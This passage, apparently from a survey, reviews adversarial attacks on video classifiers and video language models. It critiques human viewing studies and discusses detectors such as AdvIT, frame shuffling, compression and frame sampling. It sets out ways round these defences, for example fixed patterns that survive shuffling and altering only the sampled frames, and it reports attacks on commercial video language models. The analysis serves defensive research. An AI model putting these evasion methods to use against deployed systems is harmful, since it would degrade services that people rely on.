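The researchers recruited 160 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small paid tasks. Half of them rated 20 videos, ten clean and ten attacked, on a five-point scale from "very unnatural" to "very natural". They gave positive ratings to 57% of the clean videos and 51% of the attacked ones. A Mann–Whitney test, which checks whether one set of ratings tends to be higher than another, gave a p-value of 0.07.

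The p-value of 0.07 is the probability of a difference at least this large if clean and attacked videos were equally natural. It is just above the usual cut-off of 0.05, so the researchers could not rule out that the two are equally natural. This is not evidence that they are, because a study with too few people can miss a real difference.

The ratings suggest a difference. If all 80 people rated all their videos, there were 800 ratings of each kind. A simple comparison of 57% with 51% then gives a p-value of about 0.02 and a plausible range for the gap of 1 to 11 percentage points. Both calculations treat every rating as independent, although each person gave 20, so neither p-value is reliable. Still, the results don't rule out a gap of several points.

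A naturalness rating also depends on how natural the clean videos look. Only 15% of ratings for the clean videos were "very natural", perhaps because the datasets contain many small, compressed videos. An attacked video can therefore match a clean one's rating fairly easily. A viewer may notice an odd colour and still choose "somewhat natural", because the question is about overall appearance.

The other 80 participants saw ten pairs, each with a clean video and its attacked version side by side. For each pair, they could say that the first video was real, the second was, both were, neither was, or they couldn't judge.

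| Answer | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Correctly identified the real video | 32% |
| Chose the attacked video as real | 31% |
| Both real | 25% |
| Neither real | 4% |
| Unable to judge | 8% |

Cao and colleagues argue that 32% is much lower than random guessing would give. That would be true if people had to choose between two videos, but they had five possible answers, so random guessing would be right 20% of the time. A fairer comparison uses only the cases where people chose one video as real. They were right in 32 of those 63 cases, or 51%, which is very close to chance.

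The paper also reports an accuracy of 50.5%, which can be derived from the same answers by leaving out "unable to judge" and marking each video in a pair separately, so that "both real" counts as one right answer and one wrong one. By this method, participants called 62% of the clean videos real and 61% of the attacked ones.

So the participants could hardly tell which video was the original, but they were not asked whether the two videos looked different. With a typical error of 29 levels or more, the difference would probably be obvious side by side, just as people can see that two photographs have different colour filters without knowing which is the original. The result supports the view that the change is plausible, but not the paper's claim that attacked videos "look imperceptible to human eyes". Cao and colleagues' description of the changes as "observable but imperceptible" is closer,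 although the two terms contradict each other in ordinary use.

### Follow-up studies with restyled regions and logos

In *LocalStyleFool*, Cao, Li and colleagues (2024) point out that restyling a whole frame, as Cao's earlier StyleFool attack does, can produce details such as green skin. Their new attack uses segmentation software to divide the first frame into objects and surfaces. It picks large regions that influence an image classifier's output, follows them through the video, and restyles each one separately.

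One study recruited 100 people online and kept 97 questionnaires. Participants rated how natural the videos looked and how consistent they were, both within a frame and over time, on a scale from 1 to 5, where higher is better. The comparison also included STDE, an attack that pastes patches from other videos onto the picture.

| Videos shown | Average naturalness | Average consistency |
|---|---|---|
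| Clean | 3.60 | 3.92 |
| LocalStyleFool | 3.45 | 3.65 |
| StyleFool | 3.06 | 3.24 |
| STDE | 2.32 | 1.91 |

StyleFool scored about half a point below clean video for naturalness, which suggests that the earlier study, which found no significant difference, missed a real one. The two studies aren't fully comparable, because participants in this one rated clean videos and versions of them altered by three attacks. Seeing several versions of a scene may have made odd colours stand out. LocalStyleFool came closer to clean video, but the paper reports no significance tests or margins of error.

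In the test of which video looked real, 37.1% of answers were for the clean video, 34.0% for the one attacked with LocalStyleFool, 26.8% for both and 2.1% for neither. These percentages match 36, 33, 26 and 2 people out of 97, so each person probably gave one answer. Of the 69 people who chose one video, 52% were right, with a margin of error of about 12 percentage points. People who can identify the real video 60% of the time could easily produce this result.

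The stylised-logo attack by Tang and colleagues changes a much smaller area. It first builds small pictures that the classifier already gives the desired wrong label, then transfers their style to a logo. A program tries different logos, styles, sizes and positions, and learns to maximise a reward:

reward = log(probability of the target label) − μₐ · logo area − μ_d · distance to the nearest corner

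The constants μₐ and μ_d penalise large logos and logos far from a corner, respectively. If the video still gets the correct label, a random search changes pixels inside the logo. Across four datasets, untargeted attacks succeeded 95% to 100% of the time and targeted attacks 33% to 76%.

Tang and colleagues split 100 online participants evenly between two tests, each with 15 clean and 15 attacked videos. In the first, participants rated how natural the videos looked without knowing which had been attacked. They rated the clean videos only slightly more natural overall. Since broadcasters often put logos in a corner, this is reasonable evidence that the change is plausible, although Tang and colleagues report no test of whether the two sets of ratings are equivalent.

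In the second test, participants saw a clean video alongside its attacked version, knew which was which, and rated how much the attack affected the meaning. They rated more than half of the attacked videos on each dataset "very unaffected". This shows that the logo rarely interferes with understanding the action. The test doesn't measure whether people would notice the logo, because participants already knew which video to inspect.

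Another study compared logos in the corner with logos in the centre. Participants watched 20 videos of each kind and 20 clean ones, then rated how hard it was to notice "an anomalous element", from 1 (very easy) to 5 (very hard). Corner logos averaged 4.2 and central ones 2.7, which supports placing logos in the corner. But the paper doesn't give the score for the clean videos, so it's unclear how noticeable the corner logos were. A clean score of 4.3 would mean people hardly noticed them, while a score of 5 would mean some people did.

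In an earlier study of still pictures, *Adversarial Camouflage*, Duan, Ma and colleagues (2020) disguised attacks as natural features such as stains on a road sign. They showed 130 people one picture at a time and collected 1,953 judgements. People called the disguised attacks "natural and realistic" 80.7% of the time, compared with 77.3% for a gradient-based attack with a 16-level budget and 19.0% for a conspicuous patch. These researchers don't report how often people called unaltered pictures natural either, so we can't tell whether 80.7% is close to normal.

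The result for the 16-level attack contrasts sharply with the one-frame study, in which 13 or 14 of 15 people noticed changes of that size when they compared a still frame with its original. The studies used different pictures and methods, but the contrast suggests that people are much more likely to accept a change as natural when they can't see the original.

### A stronger test

A test of imperceptibility should make viewers choose between the original video and the attacked one. In each trial, they would see the original, labelled as such, followed by the original again and the attacked version in random order. They would then have to say which of the last two differed from the labelled original, even if they were guessing. Someone who can't see the change would be right half the time, and viewers' reluctance to report a change when unsure would no longer affect the score.

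Studies of attacks such as StyleFool need to tell viewers which video is the original. Without that label, viewers could see the difference clearly and still pick out the altered video only half the time, because they wouldn't know which colours were original.

Some trials should contain three identical videos. These trials have no right answer, so they would reveal a habit of choosing the second or third video, or a technical fault such as one video loading more slowly. Other trials should contain an obvious change, to confirm that people are paying attention and that their screens can show the change.

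Before starting, researchers should state how much detection they would count as practically none. For example, they might require the true rate of correct answers to be below 55%, where guessing would give 50%. They could then claim that viewers practically can't detect the changes only if the upper end of the margin of error fell below that limit. This reverses the usual burden of proof. The researchers must show that detection is low, and a small study would fail because its margin of error is wide.

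If viewers really can't see the change, the number of independent answers needed for an 80% chance of passing is about:

n = (1.645 + 0.842)² × 0.25 / margin²

The first constant sets a 5% risk of passing an attack whose true rate is at the limit, and the second sets the 80% chance of success. The test requires about 620 answers for a margin of 5 percentage points and about 3,900 for 2 points.

Answers from the same person are rarely independent, so a real study needs more than 620 answers. The usual correction multiplies n by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of answers per person and ρ is how strongly one person's answers resemble each other. With 20 answers each and a ρ of 0.05, the study needs about 1,210 answers, or 61 people. It also needs many different videos, since a change that viewers can't see in a crowd scene may be obvious against a clear sky.

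An average can hide such exceptions. If a change is invisible in 95% of videos and obvious to everyone in the other 5%, viewers will be right 52.5% of the time, which is below a 55% limit. Researchers should therefore publish results for each video as well as the average.

Testing whether a change goes unnoticed requires a separate group of people who each see only one version of the video. Half would watch the attacked video and half the clean one, and the first question should be open, such as "Did anything about this video seem unusual?" Only the answer to that question can be used to judge whether people notice the change, because afterwards they know what the study is about. If 5% of viewers report something odd in the clean version, showing that the attack adds less than 5 percentage points would take about 235 people in each half. Follow-up questions could test plausibility by asking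 those who noticed something what they thought had caused it.

Where to run a viewing study depends on the claim being tested. In online studies, people watch on phones and laptops of different sizes and brightness, at different distances and in different light, all of which affect how visible flicker is. A browser may also shrink the video or drop the single frame that an attack altered. Researchers also have little control over how people watch. StyleFool's participants took 59 minutes on average to rate 20 videos of about seven seconds each, so they may have replayed videos or left the task for a while. Testing a claim of imperceptibility therefore requires a known screen and viewing distance, and playback that shows every frame. Home screens are a more realistic test of whether ordinary viewers will notice anything, provided the researchers check that the altered frames are displayed.

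## Automatic detectors, compression and frame sampling

An attacked video usually passes through other software besides the classifier. A service may run a detector on each upload, compress the file again, and pass only a few frames to a model. The result of each step depends on properties of the perturbation that are largely unrelated to whether people can see it.

### How AdvIT checks a frame

Xiao, Deng and colleagues (2019), in *AdvIT*, built a detector on the idea that a model should give nearly the same answer for a frame and for a good prediction of that frame. It works in four steps:

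1. Software estimates the optical flow between the frame under test and each of a few earlier frames, typically one, three or five.
2. It adds a little random noise to the flow, so that an attacker can't know exactly what the prediction will look like.
3. It warps the earlier frames along the flow, which produces predicted versions of the frame under test.
4. It runs the model on the actual frame and on the predictions, and flags the frame if the answers differ too much.

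For action recognition, Xiao and colleagues measure the disagreement with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares two sets of probabilities:

KL(P, Q) = Σ P · log(P / Q)

score = ½ · [ KL(P, Q) + KL(Q, P) ]

P is the model's probabilities for the actual frames, and Q is its probabilities for the predicted frames. Suppose there are only two labels. If the model gives "surfing" 90% on the actual frames and 85% on the predicted frames, the score is about 0.01. If it gives "surfing" only 10% on the predicted frames, the score is 1.76.

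A clean frame and the version predicted from earlier frames show almost the same scene, so the model gives the same answer for both. If the video has been attacked, the predicted frame contains a shifted and slightly blurred copy of an earlier frame's perturbation. Many perturbations work only in one exact arrangement of pixels, so the model's answer changes.

AdvIT therefore compares the model's outputs, not the pixels, and its score doesn't measure flicker. It can even work best on the faintest changes. Xiao and colleagues tested it on attacks against software that locates objects, with AdvIT using one earlier frame for each prediction. Detection, by the measure explained below, was 98.3% for changes of 2 levels, 88.3% for 16 and 83.5% for 32, although people would find the 32-level change by far the easiest to see.

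They also tested an attacker who knows about the detector, and report that detection hardly changed. But in their formula this attacker alters only the current frame. The detector builds its prediction from earlier frames, so the attacker can influence the prediction only by disturbing the flow estimate. An attacker who designs the perturbation for all the frames together has much more freedom.

### What the detection figures mean

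Cao and colleagues ran AdvIT on their own restyling attack, StyleFool, and on three attacks that limit pixel changes or favour small ones. They used 50 attacked videos from each dataset, tested five frames per video, and predicted each frame from the three before it.

| Attack | C3D, UCF-101 | C3D, HMDB-51 | I3D, UCF-101 | I3D, HMDB-51 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image attack extended to video | 99% | 97% | 98% | 95% |
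| Jiang and colleagues | 97% | 94% | 96% | 93% |
| Selected regions of selected frames | 93% | 92% | 95% | 93% |
| StyleFool | 58% | 54% | 53% | 52% |

These percentages are areas under the curve (AUC), not shares of attacks caught. The AUC is the probability that the detector gives a higher score to a randomly chosen attacked video than to a randomly chosen clean one. A perfect detector has an AUC of 100%, and one that guesses has 50%. If Cao and colleagues used 50 clean videos for comparison, the margin of error near 50% would be about 11 percentage points, so the StyleFool results would be statistically indistinguishable from guessing.

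A detector with a high AUC can still miss many attacks. Most uploads are clean, so a service can tolerate only a low rate of false alarms. If the scores of clean and attacked videos follow bell curves of equal width, and the service accepts false alarms on 1% of clean videos, a detector with an AUC of 99% catches about 83% of attacks. A detector with an AUC of 92% catches only about 37%, and one with an AUC of 58% catches about 2%.

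Cao and colleagues credit StyleFool's result mainly to the flicker term in its restyling step, which keeps neighbouring frames consistent. This is plausible, but they report no AdvIT result for StyleFool without this term. Another explanation is that warping destroys a finely tuned pattern of pixels but not a new colour and texture across the whole picture.

However, when the team tried a detector trained to tell computer-generated pictures from real ones, it flagged 27% to 29% of StyleFool's videos and wrongly flagged fewer than 1% of real ones. The team counts this as a success for the attack, but a service might well use a detector that could catch more than a quarter of attacks with so few false alarms.

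### Hidden from people, from software, or from both

Xie, Wang and colleagues, in *Universal 3-Dimensional Perturbations for Black-Box Attacks on Video Recognition Systems*, tested one attack on both AdvIT and human viewers. Their universal perturbation, U3D, is built from the kind of random noise that computer-graphics artists use to make natural-looking textures. The noise varies gradually across the picture and from frame to frame. A search program tunes a few settings, such as the coarseness of the pattern, to disturb a public model's features as much as possible.

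With a budget of 8 levels, patterns tuned on C3D and HMDB-51 fooled C3D and I3D on 80% to 85% of UCF-101 videos. The smoothness itself seems to matter. The same kind of noise with random settings succeeded 40% to 43% of the time, compared with 2% to 10% for noise drawn separately for each pixel.

AdvIT had an AUC of 54% to 65% against U3D. U3D's noise changes so gradually that the frame predicted by warping has nearly the same noise as the actual frame, and the model makes the same mistake on both. Against three attacks with less consistent perturbations, AdvIT had an AUC of 97% to almost 100%. Cao and colleagues' table includes two of those attacks, so two teams have separately found that AdvIT detects them well.

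For the viewing test, students compared pairs of videos online and marked each pair "visual difference" or "no visual difference". They reported a difference in 14 of 386 pairs that contained a U3D video (3.6%) and in 7 of 354 pairs of identical videos (2.0%), a gap small enough that it could easily be chance. The students spotted the change in 304 of 356 pairs (85.4%) when Xie and colleagues ran the surveillance attack that Li, Song and colleagues had called "quasi-imperceptible".

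Examples now exist of all four combinations, although the evidence about viewers is weaker for the last two rows of the table.

| Change | What viewers notice | AdvIT's AUC |
|---|---|---|
| U3D | Almost nothing, even with the original for comparison | 54–65% |
| Li, Song and colleagues' surveillance attack | A difference in 85.4% of pairs | 97–99% |
| StyleFool | Large changes in colour and texture, which many accept as real | 52–58% |
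| 2-level changes in Xiao and colleagues' tests | Untested, but grain this faint is hard to see even in a still picture | 98–100%, on tasks other than classification |

A detector's result is therefore no evidence of whether people would see a change.

Detectors also differ in which attacks they miss. *PAT*, a paper on detecting adversarial videos, describes an earlier method that labels each frame separately and flags any frame whose label differs from its neighbours'. That method could catch an attack on a single frame, but not one that gives every frame the same wrong label.

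A defender who knows the type of attack can do better. Xie and colleagues trained a detector on U3D patterns, and it caught 45% to 57% of them, with false alarms on 4% to 8% of clean videos. They also suggest storing a picture of the empty background from a fixed surveillance camera and comparing new frames with it. A person watching the screen usually has no such picture for comparison.

### Shuffling the frames

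A defender can also try to disrupt a perturbation without detecting it. Hwang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Temporal Shuffling for Defending Deep Action Recognition Models against Adversarial Attacks*, reorder the frames before passing them to the classifier, while viewers still see the video in its normal order.

The defence shuffles the frames of every clip ten times and combines the predictions. It relies on classifiers making little use of motion. The team took 1,900 Kinetics-400 videos that four models all labelled correctly and replaced each clip with one of its frames, repeated throughout. The models still labelled 62% to 69% of them correctly. Shuffling the original frames lowers accuracy less, especially if each frame moves only a few places.

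The table shows accuracy against an iterative gradient-sign attack with a budget of 4 levels. The last column shows accuracy against an adaptive attack, which averages over many possible shuffles while it computes the perturbation.

| Model | Clean videos, shuffled | Attacked, not shuffled | Attacked, shuffled | Adaptive attack, shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I3D | 97.7% | 0.3% | 94.1% | 97.6% |
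| SlowFast | 95.9% | 2.3% | 89.1% | 94.8% |
| ir-CSN | 88.1% | 8.3% | 70.3% | 74.3% |
| X3D | 90.8% | 1.8% | 37.6% | 52.2% |

Shuffling works because the attack tunes each frame's perturbation to its position in the clip. When Hwang and colleagues attacked a clip made of one repeated picture, the perturbation still differed greatly from frame to frame. They also took single perturbed frames from attacked clips and repeated each one to fill a clip. The models classified 46% to 61% of these clips correctly, so a frame's perturbation loses most of its effect in other positions.

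The adaptive attack did less damage than the ordinary attack to all four models, which suggests that the test was too weak to show what a determined attacker could do. An attacker who knows about the shuffling can still use the ordinary attack, so a good adaptive attack should do at least as much damage. In VCR-Bench, shuffling barely reduced the success of the gradient-sign attack, though that test used other models and twice the budget.

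The simplest way round the defence is to add the same pattern p to every frame. Shuffling then moves the scene but leaves the perturbation as it was:

shuffled(video + p) = shuffled(video) + p

Hwang and colleagues measured how well such fixed patterns work without shuffling, but didn't test them with it. A fixed pattern fooled the four models 72% to 92% of the time, compared with 92% to almost 100% for the ordinary attack. It is less effective than the ordinary attack, but reordering the frames doesn't change it.

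Huang, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Delving into the Temporal Challenges of Unified Video Protection*, found a similar trade-off for perturbations added to people's videos to stop others from using them to generate fakes. Someone who wants to remove this protection can average neighbouring frames or generate new frames between them. Averaging two frames leaves a fixed pattern unchanged, shrinks unrelated noise to about 71% of its size, and cancels a pattern that reverses its sign from one frame to the next. In tests of seven such edits, perturbations computed separately for each frame lost almost all their effect, while those more consistent across frames kept more of it.

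A single repeated pattern was too weak to protect the videos. As a compromise, Huang and colleagues made each frame of the perturbation the average of its earlier frames plus a component unique to that frame.

Both defences push attackers towards perturbations that change little over time, which also flicker less but may show up when the camera pans.

### What compression removes

Almost every video people watch has been through lossy compression, which saves space by discarding detail. An encoder divides the video into groups of frames. It compresses the first frame of each group, the I frame, as a still picture. It predicts P frames from earlier frames, and B frames from both earlier and later ones. For these predicted frames, it stores only the movement and the residual, which is the difference between the actual frame and the prediction.

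The encoder splits the residual into small blocks and describes each block as a sum of coarse and fine patterns. It then rounds the strength of each pattern to a multiple of some step (quantisation). This rounding is likely to remove a small perturbation.

Suppose an encoder applies a standard cosine transform to a plain 8×8 block, which splits it into 64 patterns, and rounds the strength of each pattern to the nearest multiple of 32. If an attack moves each pixel up or down by 8 levels at random, the change spreads over all 64 patterns, with a typical strength of 8 in each. Strengths below 16 round to zero, so the encoder removes about 95% of them. If the attack instead brightens the whole block by 8 levels, the entire change goes into the coarsest pattern, with a strength of 64, and rounding preserves it. Both attacks change each pixel by the same amount, but the encoder removes most of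 the random noise and keeps the uniform brightening, which people also see more easily when it flickers.

Real encoders adapt to the scene, so the loss varies. *What Limits Robustness in Deep Image Watermarking* (2026) describes the effect on a watermark, which is also a small hidden signal, as a weakening that depends on the picture's content. It also notes that software can't compute gradients through a real encoder such as H.264, which makes it harder to design a signal that survives compression.

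In *RoVISQ*, a paper from the 2023 NDSS security conference, Chang, Javaheripi and colleagues avoided this problem by attacking neural-network encoders, which do allow gradients. In their threat model, the attacker alters the video before compression, and the classifier sees only the decompressed result. They tested universal perturbations on gesture videos from Jester, at four settings of the trade-off between file size and quality. U3D succeeded only 6.5% to 60.2% of the time, and the black-box attack by Li, Aich and colleagues 6.4% to 54.6%. Perturbations trained with compression included succeeded 70.4% to 83.3% of the time.

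Chang and colleagues describe their perturbations as the first on video classifiers to withstand compression. But Xie and colleagues had already added U3D to a live stream and re-encoded it with an ordinary H.264 encoder at about 350 kilobits per second. The attack still fooled the classifier in 44 of 50 trials, though these used only five UCF-101 videos, with ten patterns each. The two results come from different encoders, datasets and models, so they mainly show that a claim that an attack survives compression means little unless the paper names the encoder and its settings.

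Compression isn't a dependable defence once attackers plan for it. Compressing each frame as a JPEG before classification lowered the success rate of Chang and colleagues' attack on UCF-101 from about 96% to between 71% and 81%. It also reduced accuracy on clean videos by 2.5 to 7.4 percentage points.

### Before or after encoding?

An attacked video exists in at least two versions, the uncompressed data that the attack produced and the file that someone plays. Chang and colleagues call their perturbations imperceptible in the input, before compression. They asked 55 volunteers to rate the noise in compressed videos from 1 (none) to 5 (severe). The volunteers rated the originals 1 in 82.2% of answers. After an attack designed to spoil picture quality, 79.3% of answers were a 4 or a 5.

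The same perturbation can be faint before compression and obvious after it, because errors in one frame spread to the frames predicted from it. Chang and colleagues didn't run this survey on their classifier attack, which uses a version of the perturbation designed to increase the file size. In one test without a classifier, that version lowered PSNR by only 0.01 dB but nearly doubled the amount of data. Anyone monitoring network traffic could therefore see that something was wrong, even though viewers might notice nothing.

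Compression can also make an attack seem harder to see than it is. Researchers often measure the success rate on uncompressed video, but they have to save the video as a file to show it to people online. If they use lossy compression, it may remove the perturbation that viewers are supposed to look for. The success rate and the visibility results then describe different versions of the video.

The fair procedure is to encode the original and the attacked video with the same settings, decode both, and use the decoded copies for the success rate, the quality scores and the viewing test. Comparing the decoded attacked video with the uncompressed original would measure the encoder's changes along with the attacker's.

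Converting a video to another format doesn't always test whether a perturbation survives compression. *Protecting Your Video Content* (2025), which presents perturbations meant to stop AI models from describing a video, reports that they still worked after conversion from AVI to MKV with the FFV1 encoder. FFV1 is lossless, so it preserves pixel values, and the result doesn't show whether the perturbations would survive on an ordinary video site. They also survived a harder test, halving the frame size to 112×112 pixels, but only after the researchers included the resizing in the attack.

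### When the model reads only a few frames

Video language models, which answer written questions about a video, usually process only a small sample of its frames to save computation. Zhang and colleagues, who developed the CAVALRY-V attack, note that models choose these frames differently. Some take evenly spaced frames, some detect scene changes, and some have learned which frames matter.

A model that samples frames gets different evidence from a viewer who watches the whole video. A two-minute video at 25 frames per second has 3,000 frames. If the model processes every hundredth one, it gets 30 frames, four seconds apart, so it can't detect fast flicker that viewers see easily.

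An attacker who knows the rule could alter only those 30 frames. The model would then read only altered frames, while viewers would have 30 chances to notice a change, each lasting 40 milliseconds. The one-frame viewing test suggests that people might miss any one of these changes, but nobody has tested a series of 30. PSNR pooled over all frames would be 20 dB higher than for the altered frames alone.

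Choosing the frames at random, as Hosseini and colleagues proposed for Google's service, would largely remove this advantage. If the model read 30 random frames, they would include an average of 0.3 altered frames. To alter half of the frames the model reads, the attacker would have to alter about half of the video. That would give viewers and detectors far more to find, although random sampling doesn't make the model more robust.

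Zhang and colleagues altered every frame, with a budget of 16 levels, and tested the attack on models they couldn't inspect. On a set of questions about videos, it lowered GPT-4.1 Mini's average score from 1.88 to 1.70 and Gemini 2.0 Flash's from 1.59 to 1.39. A rival attack that adds one fixed pattern to every frame lowered the scores nearly as much, to 1.71 and 1.44. Like FeatureFool, it doesn't depend on which frames the model samples.

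Sparse sampling also weakens detection. AdvIT needs neighbouring frames, because optical flow can't reliably match frames taken four seconds apart. A service that gives its detector only the frames sampled for its language model would lose most of the evidence of inconsistency between frames, so the detector should run on the video at its full frame rate.
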